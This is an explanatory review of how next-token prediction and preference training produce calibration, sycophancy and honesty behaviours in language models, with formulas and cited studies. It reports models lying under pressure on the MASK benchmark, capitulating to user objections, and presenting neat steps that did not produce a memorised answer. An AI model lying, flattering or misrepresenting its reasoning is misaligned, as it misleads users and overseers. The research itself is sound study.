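# How next-token prediction and human-feedback training produce the behaviours people trust in language models

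## How language models are trained and which behaviours people rely on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it in two broad stages. First, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. Then people or automatic checks rate its answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers that rate well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built this way. Their users can seldom check every answer, so they rely on signs such as how sure the model sounds, whether it admits to not knowing something, and whether it stands by its answer when someone objects. A trust-relevant behaviour is anything a model does that people use, rightly or wrongly, as a reason to rely on it. Researchers disagree about which part of training produces these behaviours.

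### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put 0.75 on "Canberra" and 0.2 on "Sydney" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again.

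During pretraining, the first and much the longest stage, the right answer is always at hand, because somebody already wrote the next token. The training program can therefore score every prediction. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss for a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so the penalty is small when the model is unsure and large when it nearly rules out the actual token. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

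The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. If one writer in five names Sydney as Australia's capital, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.2. Such a model predicts perfectly and still writes a false sentence one time in five. A good model also uses context, and will give "Sydney" a lower probability in an encyclopedia than on a forum. Prediction on this scale does, however, require a great deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication.

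This stage produces a base model, which continues a user's text rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on post-training, explains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Developers can turn such a model into a rudimentary assistant by writing the prompt as a dialogue. Early developers did this, in one case by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The model is still only predicting text, but the dialogue makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

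### From predictor to assistant

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The standard order of its stages goes back to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it with the help of about 40 contractors and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Following earlier work on assistants, they wanted the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

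They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 continued next-token training on those examples. This step changes the training text but hardly changes the learning method. It also uses far less text than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives typical figures of 0.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 4 trillion for pretraining, or about one token for every 6,700.

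Next came comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every ranking yields a set of pairs with a winner and a loser. From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

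$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If $y$ leads by one point, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answers that people chose, the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. Only differences between rewards matter, so a reward has no natural zero. A high reward means that people would probably pick the answer, which does not guarantee that it is true. The reward is also a rough estimate. Contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues left some people's rankings out of training, the reward models predicted those people's choices about 70% of the time.

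Reinforcement learning then changes the model itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With no brake, this would drive the model towards any odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a charge for moving away from the starting point. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

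$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward of the model's answers. The other term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the model's own answers of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the model behaves exactly like the starting model, usually the SFT model, and grows as the model comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. With $\beta$ near zero, this penalty outweighs the reward and the model barely changes. A larger $\beta$ means more pressure towards high reward. Ouyang and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by $\beta$, so a large value in their paper means less pressure. The objective has an exact solution in theory, which practical algorithms approximate.

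Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. During training, the team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when the aims conflicted. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it "really" cared about. The training reward therefore differed slightly from the team's goal, and people have worried about that gap ever since.

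Later methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewrites the RLHF objective so that the model trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. AI judges can also take over much of the human work. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes one such method, Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the critiques serve as training signal. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgment with an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of Mellum 2 chose RLVR over RLHF because all their prompts allowed such a check, so they could avoid a reward model whose noise might have dominated the training.

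Most current models combine several of these. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning version of their open model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 with both human and AI feedback, and its stated aim was still a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. By Claude Opus 5, the stated aim was for the model to follow the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how it should act, but Anthropic still employs crowd workers to select preferred answers.

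### What a base model has already read

Older base models are roughly a record of how people wrote before chatbots, but newer ones may not be. Pythia, a family of research models, was trained on text collected before assistant transcripts became widespread. Šekrst points out that the pretraining text of the newer OLMo 2 includes such transcripts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the output of other language models.

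Some developers add dialogue deliberately. Many now end base training with a midtraining phase, which uses a smaller, better selection of text. In Olmo 3, that phase covers 100 billion tokens. About 6% of them are instruction data, including examples from the supervised fine-tuning set of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. The mix also includes "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues found that a mix with both instruction data and thinking traces beat one without them on every measure of the base model, so the practice will probably continue. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the Nemotron-4 models were also trained on similar question-and-answer examples before post-training.

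A base model can therefore have trained on dialogue before post-training begins. If the Olmo 3 base model flatters its users, the cause may be ordinary web text or the few billion tokens of assistant-style data at the end of its training. A base model like Pythia allows a cleaner test, but it is small and old.

### The behaviours, and what they are signs of

Most obviously, people rely on a model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the extreme case, the model abstains, for example by writing "I don't know". People also rely on a model's answers being true, whatever its confidence. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty by comparing what the model wrote with what it "believed",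 but they had no way to read its beliefs, so they checked whether its statements were true instead.

People also trust an answer more if the model keeps it when challenged. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery where the user needed correction. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate two forms of it that earlier work tended to mix. In deference, the model shifts its answer towards a view already stated in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". In capitulation, the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. In the earlier studies they collect, a bare "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

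People also expect an assistant to have a steady character, with the same manners and scruples from one conversation to the next. That character can be less stable than it seems. Šekrst tested small assistants and found that they largely reverted to base-model behaviour in describing themselves when the prompt lacked the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

A behaviour is reliable when it occurs together with what people take it to indicate. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" when not certain of the answer. InstructGPT tended to give up an informative answer rather than assert a falsehood, and the original GPT-3 was worse at this. This caution is useful because it replaces errors. A model that declined at random would look equally cautious, but users could not infer from a refusal that it was uncertain.

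Some of the behaviour people trust in language models only seems reliable. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, the model had to solve a competition problem by finding a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and adding its numerator and denominator. It set out tidy steps but subtracted the empty set once too often and arrived at 27903/32768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, yet the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic suspects the model had memorised the answer, because it found versions of such problems and their solutions in the training data. The written steps did not produce the answer, so a student would be wrong to trust the model on a new problem because its derivations look neat.

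### Three explanations

Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters, including candid ones and flatterers, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one, the Assistant. Shapira and colleagues emphasise the role of approval. Raters who favour agreement pass that preference on to the reward model, and optimising against its reward makes agreement more common. The remaining explanation is that models bluff because the statistics of prediction produce errors wherever facts follow no learnable pattern, and because tests give "I don't know" no credit while a guess might earn a point.

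These accounts can all be partly right, since flattery and bluffing need not have the same origin, but they lead to different predictions. If the characters come from pretraining, base models should already give way to users, whereas an effect of approval should appear or jump when preference training begins. Published results conflict. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) finds sycophancy well established before preference training starts, while Yao and colleagues list studies that place its origin at three different stages. The approval account also requires that raters reward agreement, which researchers can test without training a model. Researchers disagree about whether post-training damages the calibration a model gained in pretraining, and about whether developers can train one trait alone. Traits should change together if they belong to a character, but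 need not if they are separately rewarded habits. A model that flatters for approval may also represent the correct answer internally, whereas a model that guesses because the fact was never learnable has no better answer to give.

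## How the behaviours are measured

To test these predictions, researchers have to quantify each behaviour, and how they do so can change the conclusion. Some results conflict because studies used the same word for different measurements.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it already computes. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, that token's probability serves as the confidence. A longer answer has one probability per token, and their product shrinks with each added token, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead.

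Researchers can also have the model check an answer. They show it a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and compare the logits of the words "True" and "False". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula, adapted from work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022:

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

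Each $\ell$ is the highest logit among a few spellings of the word, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so equal logits give a confidence of 0.5.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number, such as "80% sure", or as a phrase from a fixed list. This works even when the developer does not release token probabilities, and ordinary users see only what the model writes. But the numbers tend to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B to label sentences as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by discarding the least confident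 23.6% of the labels, but would have to discard 39.7% to reach 98%, because no stated value allowed a cutoff in between.

### Scoring the confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

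Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 70%, so its accuracy and confidence differ by 0.20. The second has an accuracy of 60%, which matches its confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

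The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows three sets of confidences for the same 100 answers.

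| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 66% for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

A model that gives 66% confidence every time has a perfect ECE because 66 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs ECE with a ranking measure. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing 70% to 90% does not affect it as long as the order stays the same. Both poor calibration and poor ranking worsen the Brier score, so the score alone does not show which problem a model has.

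*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that the number of bins can also change ECE, and that no method can estimate true calibration error reliably without assumptions about the data. A more practical worry is that ECE can miss extreme errors. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show that two models can have the same ECE even though one makes a few wrong claims with near certainty. The Brier score differs little in such cases too, since the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.998 at 99.9%. Over the same range, log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Wu and colleagues prefer a score based on when a model should decline to answer.

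Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. They took five open models' answers to four question sets and kept the answers, stated confidences and grades fixed. They changed only the text that came before each answer when they read its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. With the original prompt, token confidence also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.57, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Which measure did better therefore depended on a choice that many papers barely describe. Changing how they estimated expected calibration error (ECE) mattered far less.

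The difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probability also depends on the language. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two errors were about equal.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark should report calibration next to its main score. If two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence drops on the other 10% is much more useful. They found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so developers would only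 have to record the model's confidence as well. The argument is a good one for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but they concede that for open-ended writing, researchers haven't settled what counts as the answer or as its confidence. Given Kim and Kang's result, a calibration figure also means little unless it is reported with the full prompt.

### Measuring how far a model yields

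The usual measure of yielding is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer after the user suggests another or objects. Yao and colleagues break a flip into parts. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities before the suggestion $s$ and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer $\hat a$ over the suggested answer $x$, in log-odds:

$$\mathrm{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \mathrm{gap}(s)=\log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)},\qquad \mathrm{push}=\mathrm{gap}_0-\mathrm{gap}(s)$$

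The model's firmness on that question is the starting gap, and the push is how much the suggestion narrowed that gap. The suggested answer can become the model's top answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

If training makes a model more confident in its initial answers, its flip rate can fall while the user's influence stays the same. For example, a model might give its own answer a probability of 0.70 and answer B a probability of 0.10. After the user writes "I think the answer is B", the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.45, so the model's answer flips. The difference between the two log probabilities has fallen from 1.95 to −0.12, a shift of about 2.06. If a second model starts at 0.98 and 0.005, the same shift reduces the difference from 5.28 to 3.21. Its own answer is still about 25 times as likely as B, so it doesn't flip.

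To avoid this confusion, Yao and colleagues sort each model's questions into five groups by firmness and compare models at equal firmness. They also control for the effect of a letter simply appearing in the prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it moved models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer is B. Without that control, much of the professor's effect would have looked like respect for expertise.

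Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, turn deference and capitulation into quantities. In one of their short stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, the researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, and the user then replies. In its simplest form, without an earlier verdict, deference is

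$$\tfrac12\big[P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{user says wrong})-P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{user says acceptable})\big]$$

This is 0 if the user's view makes no difference and 0.5 if the model always follows it. Capitulation is the extra flipping that an objection causes:

$$P(\text{flip}\mid\text{objection})-P(\text{flip}\mid\text{neutral turn})$$

In the neutral turn, the user only mentions having looked at the question again that evening. This control is necessary because models also change their answers without pressure. At one checkpoint of Olmo 3, the average probability of a flip after the neutral remark was 0.46. If an objection raised that probability to 0.60, the flip rate alone would suggest that the model yielded to the objection 60% of the time, even though the objection added only 14 percentage points.

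Even with a control, one score per model can mislead. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed moral questions to eleven commercial models with and without a line of pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge that named no answer added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge added 22. Across ten of the models, the rankings under opinions and under challenges were almost uncorrelated. The score also depends on the mix of questions. A stated opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 26 points over all the stories, and by 92 points on the ten where its own verdicts were close to evenly split.

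### When agreement is a fault

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user's claim does not warrant it, so a test for sycophancy needs a way to judge the claim. For factual questions, an answer key does this. Yang and colleagues focus on "regressive" changes, where the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and leave out "progressive" changes, where it switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

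A flip rate counts every changed answer the same way, whether or not the model reworked the problem. Huang and Zhang found both kinds of change. In an arithmetic task with known answers, pushback often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections, and at least 84% of the recalculated replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

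A claim can also deserve some weight as evidence, for instance when a specialist makes it and the model had low confidence in its answer. Yao and colleagues therefore vary the speaker from a professor to a stranger who is almost always wrong. A sensible response would depend on both who makes the claim and how confident the model was.

Sycophancy is harder to measure on matters of opinion, which have no correct answer. In one test that Yang and colleagues use, the user describes a background and some beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model agrees with the user. The model may have favoured that position anyway, so the score is hard to interpret unless a user with the opposite view also asks the same question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that most sycophancy scales also treat zero as the best score, so they cannot detect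 a model that has become biased against its users' views.

### Accuracy and honesty

A model is accurate when its answers match the facts, and honest when its assertions match what it holds to be true. A model can honestly repeat a mistake. It can also assert something under pressure that it contradicts when the pressure is absent. Tests of factual knowledge measure only accuracy, so if they are used to judge honesty, a larger model may look more honest just because it has learned more.

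Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty and accuracy separately with 1,500 examples. In each one, a prompt pressures the model to assert something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A pressured statement is a lie if it contradicts that belief, and the belief is inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. Among the models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Newer models still lied in a rerun for *Lies We Can See* (2026), where Gemma4-26B and Kimi-K2.5 got honesty scores of 55 and 58.

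*The MASK Benchmark* defines its honesty score as one minus the rate of lying, so a model that dodged every question would get full marks. In an online discussion of the benchmark, one of its creators defended this on the grounds that the test targets outright false statements. Scale AI, which helped to build the benchmark, says that people wrote the prompts to defeat particular models from 2024, so comparisons with other models may not be entirely fair.

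*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the deeper objection that a model's false answer on MASK may be role-play rather than a lie. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger models rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its answers to the neutral questions no longer reveal the relevant belief.

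Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction and prompts that offer new evidence, and the models they tested often admitted afterwards to having lied. Those admissions don't show much, since an actor would also agree that a line was false. MASK separates false statements from ignorance, but it gives weaker evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone.

### Grading by other models

People are too slow and expensive to grade hundreds of thousands of free-form answers, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini mark answers as correct or incorrect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate flattery on a scale where 5 meant neither criticism nor flattery, so the ratings could also show harshness.

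Researchers usually check an automatic grader by having people label a sample and comparing the labels. Ren and colleagues hand-labelled 150 examples and agreed with their automatic grading on 86.4% of them. That is respectable, but the grader still differed from them on about one label in seven, and the average doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Random errors mostly make differences between models harder to detect, but a grader that consistently misreads one model's style can reverse the ranking. Raw agreement can also make a grader look better than it is when one label is common. If 80% of answers are honest, a grader that marks everything honest agrees with people 80% of the time, so careful researchers correct for chance agreement. On questions of taste, human labels are an uncertain standard too, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors showed.

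Yao and colleagues do not need a grader because they read the probabilities of the option letters directly. For nearly all their models, the most probable letter matched the one the model then wrote at least 98.5% of the time. Omitting the grader removes one source of error, but people rarely put their questions to a chatbot in multiple-choice form.

### Measuring users' trust

All these measurements are of the model, but to study trust, researchers have to observe people. The easiest way is to ask them to rate how trustworthy, competent or helpful an assistant seems. These ratings record impressions, which may depend more on the assistant's tone than on its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, citing earlier studies, that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears.

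Researchers measure reliance by what people do with the model's advice. In a typical design, participants answer a question, see the model's answer and then give a final answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the person's first one. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. For questions with fixed options, researchers count how often people switch to the model's answer. They need to count this separately for right and wrong advice, because a person who accepts everything relies on the model heavily even when it is wrong.

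Researchers also ask whether people would use the assistant again, or observe whether they do. Companies care about this measure because they can collect it from many users without knowing whether any answer was correct. People may return because the assistant solved their problem or because they enjoyed the conversation, and researchers can't tell which from the return rate.

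## The view that pretraining supplies the behaviour and later training selects it

Some researchers trace an assistant's candour, caution and flattery mainly to the characters that a model learns to play during pretraining.

### Characters in a text predictor

The next line of a novel depends on who is speaking, what that person wants and what they wrongly believe. A forum reply depends on whether its writer is an expert, a crank or someone trying to be kind. A network therefore predicts such text better if it works out what sort of person is speaking or writing. Marks and colleagues describe a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's version, David sends a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to keep track of what each of them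 knows and wants. A persona is a consistent character that a model can produce in text.

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a text, and the pseudonymous writer janus described a base model as a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, named this idea the persona selection model and collected the evidence. They credit Andreas and janus and don't present the idea as new. They claimed that the Assistant is still a character in a text the network is generating, even after post-training has refined it and made it the default, and that its traits account for most of what a user sees.

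This view would explain some habits that developers probably never rewarded. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a common goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover.

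### What an answer implies about its author

Marks and colleagues also offer a rule for predicting what training will do. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, ask what sort of character would reply to $x$ with $y$. Training on that pair should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(y \mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $P(c)$ is its weight before training, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the chance that this character would give the answer.

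Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its hidden instructions secret. It could train the model to write that it doesn't know of any instructions, which is a lie, or that it can't share them. As an invented example, say the model starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is an honest character and a 5% probability that it is one that lies when convenient. If the honest character would give the false denial 2% of the time and the liar 60%, training on one such denial raises the liar's probability from 5% to about 61%. If the honest character would openly refuse 60% of the time and the liar 30%, training on one refusal instead lowers the liar's probability to under 3%. Real training changes a model much less per example, but it uses many thousands of examples. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend the open refusal. They use the same reasoning to explain why training on insecure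 code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

One weakness of the rule is that it easily fits results after the fact. Honest employees sometimes tell a small lie to keep an employer's secret. If training on the false denial left a model as honest as before, a defender of the rule could say that the denial had suggested a loyal employee rather than a liar. The rule makes a prediction only if someone states beforehand which characters would give the answer, and how much more often than others.

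A better test is to change the starting weights and keep the training examples fixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning. The rule predicts this, since the same evidence should lead to different conclusions from different starting points. The result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only trains habits one by one.

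### How shallow is later training?

If the characters already exist after pretraining, choosing one should take little data. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong instruction-follower with only 1,000 examples. Their paper, LIMA, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

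*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* tested base models without fine-tuning them, giving them a few example conversations and rough hints about what the answer should contain. The base models' answers were as similar to tuned models' answers as tuned models' answers are to each other. The hints helped determine the content, so this doesn't show that a base model would have chosen the same content unaided.

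The claim has held up less well for skills. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found in *Superficial Alignment* that performance kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. In mathematics and reasoning, a handful of examples taught a model the style of a solution, but the model could still improve considerably with more.

Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a length in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

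$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. Any prompt, training examples or altered parameters in the program count towards its length. No one can compute the minimum exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

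However, getting the best performance out of a purely pretrained checkpoint typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. So pretraining supplied the ability, but post-training made it much easier to reach. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results don't measure honesty or firmness. A short program can also change a lot of behaviour, since an instruction to agree with everything the user writes fits in under a hundred bytes.

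Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training can teach a model something new. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining text. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### Traits as directions inside the network

If the view is right, researchers should be able to find the traits inside a network before post-training begins. To do so, they use its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic method. The researchers choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt a model in two opposed ways, once to bring the trait out and once to suppress it. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

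$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Much of what the two sets share, such as grammar and topic, cancels out, leaving a direction in activation space called the persona vector, $v$. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it writes. In two open chat models, adding the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and adding the hallucination vector produced made-up information.

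A developer could also use the vectors as a warning, because a prompt that will lead to a sycophantic answer activates the sycophancy vector before the answer starts. Subtracting a vector from a finished model weakened the unwanted trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better and hardly reduced general ability. The added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so training is less likely to build that push into the parameters, and the developer removes the vector afterwards.

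The researchers also used the vectors to screen training data. They searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations for those that should shift a model most towards a trait. Training on the conversations with the highest sycophancy scores produced the most sycophantic models. Some of the flagged conversations looked innocent to people and to an AI judge. Requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to underspecified questions encouraged hallucination, perhaps because answering a vague question trains a model to fill in missing details.

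### Following the traits through training

Those experiments used finished chat models, so they can't show where the directions came from. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a man called Alex who intends harm and had the model continue from a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A judge model then discarded text that was incoherent or didn't show the trait.

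Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The traits may have formed even earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early vectors also steered the finished assistant, after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, but this is far above chance, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

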